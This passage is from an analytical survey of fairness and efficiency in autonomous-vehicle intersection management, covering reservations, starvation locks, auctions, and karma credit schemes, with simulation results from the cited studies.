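As the cap on batch size rises, BATCH approaches twice the capacity of the fixed-cycle light, while FAIR is only marginally better than the light. The delays for FAIR fit the standard formula for a single-server queue if a car following another from its own road takes about 0.97 seconds. That implies a capacity of roughly 0.59 vehicles a second for FAIR and a ceiling of about 1.03 for BATCH. Capacity on real roads could well be lower. *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios* tests the slot system in a separate simulator and puts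 its limit at 650 to 750 vehicles an hour per lane, compared with about 1,060 implied for FAIR.

FAIR serves vehicles in arrival order, which produces no order reversals, but at the highest traffic level its delays vary about three times as much as those under BATCH. If fairness is measured by how evenly waiting is distributed, BATCH is the better choice, at least at this crossing.

### When traffic lights do better

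Reservations can lose their advantage over traffic lights when the roads are unequal. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) constructs three cases in which reservations granted in arrival order cause more delay than traffic lights.

In one case, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane local road. Every 6 seconds the junction can pass six cars from the main road or two from the local road, because a single local car blocks all three main lanes. Cars arrive on both roads at these rates for 12 seconds, and then no more arrive. If the signal gives the main road priority, its twelve cars cross without delay and the four local cars wait 12 seconds each, a total of 48 seconds. Under arrival order, three main-road cars and one local car cross every 6 seconds. Drivers on both roads then wait 6 seconds on average, but the total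 delay doubles to 96 seconds.

Arrival order doesn't shorten the longest waits. Four drivers wait 12 seconds under either rule, and arrival order makes eight more drivers wait 6 seconds. The only other difference is that the four longest waits no longer all fall on the local road, which may still matter if the same people use that road every day.

The timing of bookings can also put the main road at a disadvantage. A car can't request a slot until it knows when it will arrive, which Levin and colleagues assume happens when it enters the last stretch of road before the junction. Two cars on a long, otherwise empty side road can therefore book before a group of six on the main road that has just left the previous junction. Coordinated lights would have let the six through with a total delay of 12 seconds, compared with 36 under arrival order. The coordinator could cancel the earlier booking,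 but a selfishly programmed car might ignore the cancellation, which would be dangerous.

The most serious case involves drivers' choice of route. At a fork, drivers can choose a main road that takes 80 seconds and carries up to 2,400 cars an hour, or a local road that takes 60 seconds and carries up to 1,200. The two roads meet again at a junction that 1,800 cars an hour need to pass through.

Suppose a traffic light at that junction gives the main road 60 seconds of green and the local road 10. A driver on the local road waits about 26 seconds on average, which is more than the 20-second saving. Everybody therefore takes the main road, which has plenty of room.

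Now a reservation system that serves cars in arrival order replaces the light. Local drivers hardly wait, so the local road is faster and everybody takes it. It can carry only 1,200 of the 1,800 cars that arrive each hour, so a queue forms before the fork and grows by 600 cars an hour. After one hour, a driver joining the queue needs half an hour to reach the fork. No driver gains by choosing the main road, because drivers reach the fork after they have waited in the queue, and from there the local road is still 20 seconds quicker.

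Delay stays close to zero on both approaches to the junction, so its coordinator can't detect the problem. To prevent it, the coordinator would have to charge local drivers a toll or make them wait, even when nobody is coming the other way. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the coordinator couldn't justify that to the person waiting.

Levin and colleagues then simulated parts of Austin, Texas, using data from the regional planning organisation. The table gives the average travel time per vehicle in minutes.

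| Network and share of predicted demand | Existing controls | Reservations in arrival order |
|---|---|---|
| Two main roads with five signals, 100% | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| Freeway corridor, 70% | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| Downtown area, 100% | 15.5 | 7.5 |

Reservations halved travel times downtown, where most junctions join similar streets and drivers can route around a bad one. On the freeway they added delay, mostly for cars joining from the ramps. Levin and colleagues suspect that the freeway's extra lanes let its cars submit more requests. Arrival order seems to have given the ramps too little priority, although it gave the minor road too much in their small examples.

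These problems come from granting reservations in order of arrival, not from reservations themselves, since a coordinator could reproduce any traffic light by granting slots only to cars that would have had a green. *Incorporating insights from signal optimization into reservation-based intersection controls* (2019) uses policies from signal timing instead of arrival order and finds them effective and easy to implement.

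### Side streets that never get a turn

Under Dresner and Stone's rule, a car on a side street can wait indefinitely because the coordinator keeps no record of earlier rejections and so does not give the car a better chance after each one.

Au, Shahidi and Stone (2011), in *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management*, replaced arrival order with a batch policy that takes waiting time into account. The coordinator holds incoming requests, each of which may propose several arrival times. Every half second, it takes the requests with arrival times in the next 3 seconds or so and sorts them by a cost

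$$f(w) = a\,w^b$$

where $w$ is the estimated time the car has been waiting. Au and colleagues set $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so a car that has waited 20 seconds counts four times as much as one that has waited 10. The coordinator tries to grant the costliest requests first.

Sorting alone doesn't guarantee that a car gets a turn, because reservations from earlier batches may still block it. Au and colleagues therefore added a lock. Once a car's cost passes 700, after about 26.5 seconds of waiting, the coordinator refuses reservations to all cars whose paths would cross that car's path until the waiting car has a reservation.

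Au's (2011) appendix of proofs to *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* proves that this makes the junction live, meaning that every waiting car eventually gets through, provided that cars whose requests fail keep asking. A car's cost rises as it waits, so any car that waits long enough becomes locked. Each round of processing serves at least one locked car, and only a finite number of cars can have a higher cost. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes, and it also requires the cars ahead in the lane and the higher-cost cars on other roads to keep asking. A broken-down car whose driver program stops sending requests could undo the guarantee for everyone behind it.

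Au and colleagues simulated a busy three-lane road crossing a quieter one, with 100 one-hour runs for each setting. Traffic ranged from 72 to 2,200 vehicles an hour per lane on the main road and was 360, 540 or 720 on the side road. Contrary to the worry behind the design, the main road suffered under arrival order. Only the first car in each lane could send a request, so one car from the side road could hold up several lanes of the main road, much as in Levin and colleagues' example. Au and colleagues expect the side road to suffer more if cars further back can also send requests.

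The batch policy still cut the average delay by a factor of about 3.6 with 540 vehicles an hour per lane on the side road and heavy traffic on the main one, though waits on the side road became slightly longer. With equal traffic on both roads, it performed about as well as arrival order, and slightly worse when traffic was very heavy. The experiments show that the policy is efficient, but they are a weak test of its protection against starvation because the side road wasn't starving.

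A whole network can lock up even if every junction is live, because cars can form a ring in which each one waits for the space held by the next. Au and colleagues prove, for a simplified road network, that every car reaches its destination if no such blockage forms and if the junctions and the drivers' rules for yielding are fair. They leave open how to prevent the blockage. The protocol in *Rules of the Road* (Cai, 2020) has a similar limit. It guarantees safety in any traffic, but it guarantees that every car makes progress only when traffic is sparse.

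### A penalty on order reversals

A lock protects the person who has waited longest, but it does nothing about smaller losses of position. The simulations by Ghori and colleagues, which cut order reversals by about half, put a price on each reversal instead. Their coordinator takes over the cars when they come within a set distance of the crossing. Every tenth of a second it plans all their movements for the next 6 seconds by minimising

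$$J = J_{\text{dev}} - J_{\text{vel}} + J_{\text{rev}}$$

where $J_{\text{dev}}$ penalises departures from each car's target path and speed, $J_{\text{vel}}$ rewards speed, and $J_{\text{rev}}$ adds a penalty for each pair of cars that would cross in the wrong order. The coordinator carries out only the first step of the plan and then plans again. Although Ghori and colleagues call the reversal term a constraint, the coordinator can break arrival order whenever the gain in speed is large enough.

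The tests used arrival rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 vehicles a second on each of two single-lane roads. With control starting 80 metres out, the penalty raised total delay by 4.6% at the lowest rate, 6.7% at the middle rate and 7.7% at the highest. Fairness by this measure adds proportionally more delay in heavier traffic, when grouping is more useful.

The percentages amount to little time per car. At the highest rate, more than a thousand cars crossed, so the penalty added at most about 0.02 seconds per car. Reversals were also small, as cars that lost or gained position moved only about 1.2 places on average, with or without the penalty.

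Ghori and colleagues also varied the control distance from 40 to 200 metres. At the highest traffic level without the penalty, starting control at 80 metres instead of 40 cut total delay from 341 to 305 seconds and reversals from 616 to 572. Starting even earlier brought no further improvement. With the penalty, the 40-metre zone produced no results, because respecting arrival order takes more room. Going from 80 to 200 metres cut reversals only from 261 to 255 and slightly increased delay.

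Ghori and colleagues attribute the plateau to the difficulty of coordinating more cars at once, having checked that the solver was finding near-optimal plans. The 6-second planning horizon may also contribute. The simulated cars travel at up to 15 metres per second, so the coordinator cannot plan all the way to the crossing for a car more than 90 metres away, which is about where the gains stop. A longer horizon might therefore make earlier intervention more useful, but they did not vary it.

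They did not vary the size of the penalty either, so the results show only one point on the trade-off. A stronger penalty might remove many of the remaining reversals, but with greater drawbacks. The penalty also applies to the total number of reversals, so the coordinator can still let the same car be overtaken repeatedly. A lock like Au and colleagues' would be a natural addition. The simulation treats cars as points on two one-way lanes, with no turns.

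### Allocating by aversion to inequality

*Fair and Safe* (Shi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates deciding who goes first from avoiding crashes. In the upper layer, a coordinator gives one car at a time the right to follow its planned path, and may switch to a different car many times a second. In the lower layer, each car's controller steers it and keeps it away from the others.

The coordinator works out a payoff $p_i$ for each car from three quantities: how long it has waited without control, how long ago it last had control, and its share of control over the last 50 time steps. It excludes cars that had control for at least half of those steps, unless that would exclude everyone. It then picks the car with the highest value of

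$$p_i - \frac{\beta_1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(p_j - p_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_2}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(p_i - p_j, 0) + \delta v_i$$

where $N$ is the number of cars and $v_i$ measures how far a car's speed is from the average. The two sums come from behavioural economics, where they describe people who dislike having less than others and, to a lesser degree, dislike having more. Shi and colleagues typically set $\beta_1$ to 1.5, $\beta_2$ to 0.5 and $\delta$ to 0.3.

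The two inequality sums do not change the order of the cars' payoffs. For example, three cars with payoffs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 score 0.65, 0.275 and −0.625 without the speed bonus. The order is always preserved with these settings, because raising a car's payoff by one unit raises its score by at least half a unit. The sums can therefore change who goes first only by changing how much the payoff counts relative to the speed bonus.

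The payoff's credit for waiting stops growing after 10 time steps, which is half a second at most, so a car that has waited a minute gets no more credit than one that has waited half a second. The formula as printed also favours cars that have had control recently, although Shi and colleagues explain that it should favour cars that haven't, so this may be a misprint. Either way, the rule has no counterpart to Au and colleagues' lock and doesn't guarantee against starvation.

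Shi and colleagues compared their system with an all-way stop by simulating a four-way junction with two lanes on each approach, at 990, 2,010 and 3,600 vehicles an hour. The table shows results for equal traffic on all four approaches, with their system first in each pair.

| Vehicles per hour | Average delay (s) | Standard deviation of delay (s) | Smallest gap between cars (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
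| 990 | 0.24 / 0.50 | 0.13 / 0.18 | 1.58 / 3.48 |
| 2,010 | 4.88 / 6.10 | 2.62 / 2.84 | 0.14 / 3.52 |
| 3,600 | 2.18 / 5.28 | 1.26 / 2.66 | 3.42 / 3.47 |

The claim of near-perfect fairness rests mainly on Jain's index, which equals 1 when everybody has the same share. It was about 0.95 in heavy traffic, compared with 0.84 for the stop signs. But the index is based on how many times each car had control, and drivers care about delay. At 2,010 vehicles an hour, delays were almost as uneven as at a stop sign.

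Oddly, the average delay was also more than twice as long at 2,010 vehicles an hour as at 3,600. Every throughput figure is a multiple of 30 vehicles an hour, as it would be if cars were counted for two minutes, so the runs may have been very short.

No cars collided, but a gap of 14 centimetres is far below the controller's minimum safety distance setting of 2 metres. The safety layer makes the smallest change to steering and acceleration that keeps a car outside a zone around each of the others. A slack term relaxes this limit when no allowed manoeuvre would satisfy it, so the layer doesn't strictly guarantee safety. The simulated cars could accelerate and brake at up to 15 metres per second squared, about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity and well beyond what ordinary cars can do.

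The experiments don't measure how much efficiency is lost by adding the fairness terms. Stop signs are a weak baseline, and so are the pre-timed signals in a further test by Shi and colleagues, where their system cut average delay by more than 40%. Measuring the loss would require running the same system without the fairness terms, as Ghori and colleagues did with theirs.

The speed bonus might also be open to abuse. A car scores higher the more its speed differs from the average, so a driver program could gain priority by approaching the junction unusually slowly or fast.

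## Auctions for the right to cross first

The rules described so far can take into account a car's place in the queue, its waiting time and its speed, but not its passenger's reason for travelling. Somebody about to miss a flight gets no priority over somebody going shopping. An auction lets people offer more money when crossing sooner matters more to them. Each car's driver program adds a bid to its request, and the coordinator gives the next crossing to the highest bidder. Researchers have proposed many versions, and the results below all come from simulation.

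### How the bidding works

Suppose two lanes cross and only one car can go next. The front car in lane A would pay up to 10¢ to go first, and the front car in lane B up to 20¢. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid, so the car in lane B crosses and pays 10¢.

Car B has no reason to bid anything but 20¢. A bid of 12¢ would win at the same price, and a bid of 8¢ would lose a crossing that car B values at 20¢ and could have had for 10¢. Bidding more than 20¢ would matter only if the rival also bid more than 20¢, and then car B would pay more than the crossing is worth to it. A single auction of this kind is therefore strategy-proof. The 10¢ price is also car A's own valuation of the delay from going second, so car B pays for the delay it imposes, much as Briscoe proposed for computer networks.

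Suppose the second car in lane A would pay 15¢ to move up one place. It can't overtake, so it can move up only if the car ahead goes. *Auction-Based Traffic Management* (Schepperle and Böhm, 2008) and *Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) both let cars add to the bid of the car at the front of their lane. With this rule, lane A bids 25¢ in total and beats lane B. Its two cars split the 20¢ price in proportion to their bids, so the front car pays 8¢ and the second pays 12¢.

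The second car has paid only to move to the front and must bid again to cross. Carlino and colleagues point out that cars with larger budgets could keep arriving on the other road and outbidding it, which would waste its payment.

Splitting the price also weakens the incentive to bid honestly. If the front car in lane A bids 6¢ instead of 10¢, the lane still wins by 21¢ to 20¢, and the front car's share falls from 8¢ to 5.7¢. If the second car also underbids, offering 11¢, the lane bids only 17¢ and loses. To test such tactics, Schepperle and Böhm randomly lowered bids by up to 20% and contributions from behind by 10 to 50% in preliminary runs, and saw no significant effect. But random cuts are a weaker test than driver programs that search for the lowest winning bid would be. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) lets only front cars bid and designs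 the auction so that honest bidding remains the best strategy as new cars arrive. However, this gives an urgent passenger further back no say.

### Who crossed sooner

Schepperle and Böhm simulated a four-way junction with two lanes on each approach, in one-hour runs. They gave each driver a random value per second of waiting, which the driver bid honestly. They compared their auctions with a version of Dresner and Stone's reservations in arrival order. Their main measure was weighted waiting time, which is each driver's wait multiplied by that driver's value per second.

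If each car could book a crossing time as soon as it came within range, it would usually be the only bidder, and cars would cross in arrival order. Under the Free Choice design, the coordinator therefore opens future crossing times in blocks, so that several cars compete for each block. Free Choice reduced weighted waiting at every traffic level. The largest reduction was 38.1% when each car had to clear the junction before the next from its lane could enter, and 27.8% when cars could share the junction as fully as possible. The unweighted average wait was at worst slightly longer than in arrival order, so high bidders' gains came largely from longer waits for low bidders.

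Another design, Clocked, sold crossings in fixed blocks of time. When cars could share the junction fully, it did worse than arrival order even on weighted waiting, so accounting for urgency doesn't make up for leaving the road empty. Neither design protects against starvation, so Schepperle and Böhm suggest suspending the auctions whenever a car's wait passes a limit.

*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) describes an auction for the tiles of Dresner and Stone's grid. The coordinator collects bids for one second, then spends another searching for the set of compatible requests with the highest total value. Winners pay their own bids, because the equivalent of second-price payment takes too long to compute for bundles of tiles. This gives driver programs a reason to bid less than a crossing is worth to them.

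At a single junction, with bids averaging 100¢, high bidders had about 30% less delay than low bidders. Bids above $10 reduced delay little further, since even a very rich driver gets stuck behind slower cars. In heavy traffic, the average delay was clearly longer than when cars crossed in order of arrival, because one bid of 200¢ can beat three bids of 60¢ from cars that could all have crossed together.

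Vasirani and Ossowski say that a low bidder can't be refused forever, because a car refused at the line stops the cars behind it from bidding. But this only blocks bids from its own lane, and doesn't seem to prevent cars on the crossing road from repeatedly outbidding the low bidder.

They then simulated a simplified map of Madrid with more than 11,000 cars setting out within 50 minutes. Each junction had a minimum price, which rose by the same percentage by which demand exceeded a target. Drivers took the shortest route on which they could afford every junction. Compared with arrival order, average travel time fell on 30 of 42 routes. It dropped from 57 to 27 minutes on one busy route but rose from 18 to 22 on another. Delay also depended on the bid:

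| Bid per junction | Extra travel time compared with an unobstructed trip |
|---|---|
| Under 50¢ | 114% |
| 50–100¢ | 73% |
| 100–150¢ | 67% |
| 150–200¢ | 58% |

Vasirani and Ossowski don't give the same breakdown for arrival order, so it's unclear whether the lowest bidders gained or lost. Most of the average gain seems to come from spreading traffic across the city. Junction prices without an auction gave slightly shorter travel times than the auction did, and drivers in the arrival-order runs always took the shortest route, even when it was congested.

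### Bidding from a wallet

Carlino and colleagues gave each car a "wallet agent", a program that bids from a budget for the whole trip. The standard wallet divides the money left by the number of junctions left, so a car with $2 and eight junctions to go bids 25¢. It never pays toward the bids of cars ahead, so these simulations didn't test that kind of contribution.

A "system agent" can also multiply bids. One multiplier grows with each second a car has stood still. The system agent adds 1¢ to the bid before multiplying, so a car that bids nothing and has stood for 30 seconds counts as bidding 30¢, but pays nothing if it wins. Other multipliers are meant to improve traffic flow, for example by favouring cars bound for emptier roads.

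The simulations covered 30,000 trips over three hours on the street maps of four US cities, with budgets spread evenly from $0 to $5. The table gives the average trip time in minutes. "Equal bids" means every driver's bid counts the same.

| City | Arrival order | Equal bids | Auction | Equal bids with system agent | Auction with system agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 80.8 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 72.3 |
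| Baton Rouge | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| San Francisco | 31.4 | 31.3 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| Seattle | 78.6 | 48.8 | 44.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 |

The auction beat arrival order in three cities, but differences in bids did not always account for most of the saving. Equal bids achieved 87% of the saving in Seattle and almost none of it in San Francisco. The differences between cities are hard to explain because there were only three runs per setting and Carlino and colleagues set the multipliers by hand.

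The Seattle results also give a rough idea of who gained. The average trip under the auction took 44.4 minutes, or 41.6 when each trip is weighted by the driver's budget. If travel time fell linearly with budget, trips would have taken about 36 minutes for drivers with $5 and 53 for drivers with nothing. Drivers with nothing would still have had much shorter trips than in arrival order, though about four minutes longer than with equal bids.

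The system agent was partly meant to protect these drivers. By the same estimate, it cut the gap in trip time between the richest and poorest drivers from 17 minutes to 9, but trips for drivers with nothing to spend took about 63 minutes, ten minutes longer than without it. But in Baton Rouge, it shortened trips and left almost no gap.

### Urgency or wealth

The case for auctions is that the coordinator has no other easy way to learn who is in a hurry. In *Ethical Principles for the Design of Next-Generation Traffic Control Technology* (2014), the philosopher McPherson and the traffic engineer Mladenović criticise fixed rules for neglecting people's individual need to cross. If a bid measures what a delay costs someone, serving the highest bids first keeps the total cost low.

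But a bid measures that cost in money, and money matters more to people who have less of it. If $h_i$ is the harm a delay does to person $i$ and $m_i$ is how much a cent matters to them, an honest bid is

$$b_i = \frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

Suppose a cleaner who may lose a job by being late bids 30¢, and a lawyer on the way to lunch bids 50¢. If a cent matters three times as much to the cleaner, waiting would harm the cleaner nearly twice as much as the lawyer, but the lawyer goes first. Second-price payment leads both to bid honestly but does not correct this bias. Schepperle and Böhm's weighted waiting time has the same bias, because it gives more weight to a rich driver's time.

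The force of the objection depends on why bids differ. If urgency varies a great deal from trip to trip and incomes vary little, bids mostly track urgency. *Urban Priority Pass* (2025) describes a scheme that sells priority at traffic lights for a period of time, so drivers don't have to bid at every junction. In a simulation of a Manhattan-like street grid, delays for pass holders fell by up to 40%, and a market in passes favoured people in need over people with high incomes. But any such model has to assume drivers' urgency and incomes, so the result is weak evidence of how real drivers would bid.

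The prices are assumptions too. At Vasirani and Ossowski's average bid of 100¢, a commuter crossing ten junctions each way would offer $20 a day. A simulation summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Using Connected Vehicle Technology to Implement a Pay for Priority System* (2017) charged at most 1.4¢ per request, or up to 28¢ a day for the same commute. That price would exclude few people, but priority would give little advantage if nearly everybody paid for it.

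### Equal budgets and returned revenue

Carlino and colleagues also suggest replacing money with credits. Every driver would get the same number each week or month, to spend on one fast trip or spread over many. The credits would go to drivers, not cars, so that nobody could get more by buying a second car. This removes the advantage of wealth, but a commuter who crosses twenty junctions a day must spread the credits more thinly than somebody who crosses two. Karma schemes also give credits to those who yield.

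Another reply is to give the money back. Vasirani and Ossowski mention that rich drivers' payments could help maintain roads for everyone. The two front cars show why the use of the revenue matters. Going first is worth 20¢ to car B and 10¢ to car A. If each is equally likely to arrive first, arrival order gives them average gains of 10¢ and 5¢. Under the auction, car B always goes first and pays 10¢, so it still gains 10¢, while car A gains nothing. The operator collects 10¢, which is the entire 5¢ improvement over arrival order plus the 5¢ that car A lost. If the operator refunds half the price to each car, car B gains 15¢ and car A gains 5¢, so neither is worse off than under arrival order.

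But the refund creates a new incentive to inflate bids. Car A could bid 19¢, lose as before, and collect 9.5¢. Returning the money through lower taxes, as Schepperle and Böhm suggest, would almost remove that incentive, but the benefit might not reach the people who waited. They also mention refunds in proportion to waiting time, which would reach those people but would reward cars for waiting longer than they need to.

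Cars could instead pay each other. In *Towards Valuation-Aware Agent-Based Traffic Control* (Schepperle, Böhm and Forster, 2007), cars receive slots in arrival order and can then sell them. If car A arrives first, car B can buy its place for between 10¢ and 20¢, and both gain. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) also lets vehicles trade time. Poorer drivers would still wait more often, but they would be paid for it, and a driver who yields voluntarily for a price is hard to call a victim. However, buyers would want to understate their urgency, and sellers would want to overstate theirs.

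Santos, Fernández and colleagues examine Vasirani and Ossowski's system under Spanish law in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (2024). Ossowski is a co-author. They find that charging for a crossing is not discriminatory in itself, but that the system as designed would violate freedom of movement, because roads are public property and no car can cross for free. They would require a free crossing after a longer, announced wait, or else a free alternative route. They also call for a maximum price and for emergency vehicles to cross first, for free. Discounts could depend on income, passenger numbers or how little public transport an area has.

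A maximum price would limit what rich drivers could gain. At the busiest times, though, several cars would bid the maximum, and the coordinator would need another rule to choose between them. A discount for passengers would help the bus with 40 people. Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025) pursue a similar aim by combining a second-price auction for green time with priorities that policymakers set between modes of transport.

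### What the public thinks

*Urban Priority Pass* notes that no existing scheme gives individual drivers priority at junctions, so there is no experience of paid priority to learn from. The closest evidence is about attitudes to tolls and road pricing.

Souche, Raux and Croissant surveyed people about the justice of urban tolls and found that they considered tolls less unjust when these held drivers responsible for reducing pollution. Respondents also judged compensation partly on moral grounds. In *Fairness in Road Pricing Policies*, Dijkstra (2025) surveyed 107 people in the Netherlands and found that those who thought a scheme fair were much more likely to accept it. People who trusted the authorities to use the revenue responsibly also tended to be more supportive. Students made up 36% of the sample but only 8% of the population, so the results are weak evidence about the Dutch public.

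Dijkstra also found that charges based on distance or emissions often seem fairer than congestion charges, possibly because people see them as payment for road use or pollution. A bid for a place in the queue has no such link, so people might well dislike it more than an ordinary toll, particularly when they can watch the winner drive past.

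## Priority credits that cannot be bought

Bidding with money rewards wealth as well as urgency. Karma schemes keep the auction but replace money with credits that have no use outside the scheme and that participants may not sell. The basic version works as follows:

1. Each participant starts with the same number of credits.
2. When two participants want the resource at the same moment, each submits a sealed bid no larger than its balance.
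3. The higher bidder goes first, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winner pays its bid, either directly to the participant who yielded or into a common pot that the coordinator divides equally among everybody.

The total number of credits stays the same, and people who yield today can outbid others later. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two cars with 9 credits each. One is in a hurry and bids 6, and the other bids 2 and yields. The winner's 6 credits are then split equally between the two cars, which leaves the winner with 6 and the other car with 12.

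No road uses such a scheme, but US food banks use something close to it to divide donated food. They bid "shares" for donations, and the shares that winners spend go back to all the food banks each day, in proportion to the number of people each serves. Elokda and colleagues report that the system made donations flow much more freely and that food banks save most of their shares for times when other donations are scarce.

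### Two drivers who keep meeting

Urgency here means the harm that yielding does to a participant on a given occasion. Suppose two drivers meet at the same crossing every day, and each independently has an urgency of 1 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. If a coin toss decides who yields, the average harm per meeting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. A coordinator with access to both urgencies would make the less urgent driver yield. The harm would then be 10 only when both urgencies were 10, in 4% of meetings, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.36.

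The two methods differ only in the 32% of meetings where exactly one driver is urgent. Sending the wrong driver first then costs 9 more than it should. If that happens in a share $p$ of those meetings, the average cost is

$$1.36 + 2.88\,p$$

A coin toss gives $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Credits should lower $p$ because drivers can bid more when their trips are urgent. If both drivers follow the same bidding rule and never bid less when their trips are urgent, $p$ can't exceed one half. It rarely reaches zero, because a driver with an urgent trip sometimes has no credits left.

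Suppose each driver bids one credit when urgent and nothing otherwise, and the winner pays the other driver directly. If they start with one credit each, the average cost is 1.82. It falls to 1.48 with five each and 1.42 with ten each, because the drivers run out less often. If both drivers instead always bid everything they have, one of them soon holds all the credits, wins, hands them over and loses the next time. They end up taking turns, at an average cost of 2.8.

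The one-credit rule depends on drivers not bidding when their trips aren't urgent. A driver with nine credits loses little by bidding one on an ordinary day, and if both drivers do that, it is harder to tell from their bids whose trip is more urgent.

### Choosing a bid

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, work out how self-interested participants would bid. In their model, a large population meets in random pairs, and nobody knows anyone else's urgency or balance. A participant with urgency $u$ and balance $k$ chooses the bid $b$ that solves

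$$V(u,k) = \max_{0 \le b \le k}\Big[-u\,P(\text{yield} \mid b) + \gamma \sum_{u',k'} P(u',k' \mid u,k,b)\,V(u',k')\Big]$$

$V$ is the value of being in that position, and $u'$ and $k'$ are the urgency and balance at the next meeting. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the participant cares about later meetings. Credits have value only because of the second term. A higher bid makes yielding less likely now but leaves fewer credits for next time.

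Elokda and colleagues look for a stationary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing how they bid and the distribution of urgencies and balances stays the same from round to round. They prove that at least one exists whenever the average number of credits per person is a whole number, but leave open whether there is only one and whether people would learn to reach it.

They then computed equilibria for people who usually have an urgency of 1 and occasionally 10, and simulated 200 participants with 1,000 meetings each. When participants were patient, the credits were nearly as efficient as a coordinator that knew everyone's urgency. The credits also spread turns and costs much more evenly than that coordinator did.

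This breaks down when participants are impatient, because those who care only about the present bid all their credits. With direct payment, one participant at a time then ends up with all the credits and everyone else ties at zero, so coin tosses decide almost every meeting. The common pot preserves some turn-taking and performed better at every level of patience, but somebody has to run it.

With unlimited patience ($\gamma = 1$), the equilibrium is the one-credit rule from the example. The total cost stays low, but people spend nothing on ordinary days, so the credits no longer spread turns evenly.

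The scheme is still not strategy-proof, unlike a single second-price auction. The best bid depends on a participant's balance and expected needs as well as on present urgency. Elokda and colleagues argue that this matters little if the resource goes to the most urgent person. That argument is reasonable for people who can solve the equation above or have software to do it.

### A fast lane paid for in credits

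*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a model of a morning commute, in which 9,000 people a day drive through a bottleneck that handles 60 vehicles a minute. The scheme turns a fifth of that capacity into a fast lane that never has a queue. Each commuter picks a departure time and a bid, and the highest bidders in each 15-minute interval use the fast lane. At the end of the day, everybody gets an equal share of the credits collected. Elokda and colleagues calculated the equilibrium and compared it with no control and with the best possible toll on the fast lane, but they did not run a field trial.

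When all commuters had the same pattern of urgency, the credits and the toll did equally well. Both cut the average queuing delay by about 20% and the average travel cost by about 30%. The results differed when a fifth of commuters valued their time six times as highly as the rest, to represent higher incomes. Under the toll, the high earners filled the fast lane and never queued, while the others waited 37 minutes, as long as with no control. Under the credit scheme, both groups waited about 30 minutes.

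Elokda and colleagues also prove that every group does better on average than with no control if all commuters want to arrive at the same time and weigh queuing against lateness in the same proportions. In further calculations, groups with different preferred arrival times still gained.

The equality between incomes depends on the assumption that a higher income makes every delay proportionally more costly but doesn't change how often someone has an urgent need. This may not be true. A cleaner who could lose a job by arriving late probably has an urgent need every morning, while a lawyer may have one only before a hearing. In the model, four groups had the same average urgency but different patterns. People whose urgency jumped to 11 one day in ten gained more than people whose urgency was always 2, because people with a steady need have no less urgent days on which to save credits.

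A refinement returns four times as many credits to people who travel at the edges of the rush hour as to those who travel in the middle. It cut queuing by a further 36% compared with the toll. The comparison favours the credits because the toll affects only the fast lane, while the refined scheme also rewards people in the slow lane for travelling at quieter times. A toll that paid people to leave early might work about as well.

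### Credits and Nash welfare

In their 2025 paper, Elokda and colleagues connect karma to long-run Nash welfare, the product of everybody's average gains, which is what proportional fairness maximises. They assume a population so large that the lowest winning bid settles at a steady price $b$. Each participant then only has to decide how often to take the resource at each level of urgency. If one resource serves $c$ of $n$ people per round and everyone has equal rights, participant $i$ solves

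$$\max_{\chi_i}\ \sum_u \sigma_i(u)\,u\,\chi_i(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b\sum_u \sigma_i(u)\,\chi_i(u) \le \frac{b\,c}{n}, \quad 0 \le \chi_i(u) \le 1$$

Here $\sigma_i(u)$ is the share of rounds in which the participant has urgency $u$, and $\chi_i(u)$ is the chance that it takes the resource in such a round. The price cancels out of the constraint, so each participant can have the resource in a share $c/n$ of rounds and chooses which ones. In a karma equilibrium, everybody makes the best such choice, the price matches demand to what the resource can serve, and each participant spends on average what it receives from the pot. This is coarser than the stationary Nash equilibrium, which also tracks balances.

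If the resource serves half the people in each round, a person with the same pattern of urgency as the two drivers uses it in every urgent round, which is a fifth of all rounds, and takes their remaining turns in ordinary rounds. The average cost is 0.5 per person, or 1 per pair. This is lower than the 1.36 at the crossing because a large crowd always has enough people who can wait.

The theorem is that the allocation with the highest long-run Nash welfare is a karma equilibrium. It depends on several assumptions:

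- More people want each resource than it can serve.
- Each person's urgency varies independently from round to round, and the scheme itself doesn't change it.
- People care about the distant future as much as the present.
- Spending has to match income only on average, so the model ignores the urgent day when somebody has run out.
- The problem is "Nash-balanced", a condition on how much people lose because nobody can be served more than every time.

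With a single resource and equal rights, a problem is Nash-balanced if the allocation with the highest Nash welfare gives everybody the same share of turns. This condition can easily fail. Suppose the resource can serve half the people at a time. Half the people always have an urgency of 1, and the other half have an urgency of 10 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. Nash welfare is highest when the steady group gets the resource 90% of the time and the others get it only when they are urgent, whereas karma gives both groups 50%. The occasionally urgent people would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their urgency under the 90/10 allocation, so a scheme that relies on their own reports could hardly sustain it.

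The theorem is more useful when there are several resources, because people with different needs can then trade one for another. The ten departure intervals of the morning commute satisfy the condition, and commuters end up with different mixtures of early and late slots. Elokda and colleagues argue that the condition isn't very restrictive, but they have not fully worked out when it holds. Some problems have no karma equilibrium. For example, if a few people want only an unpopular resource, they always have enough credits to get it and keep accumulating more.

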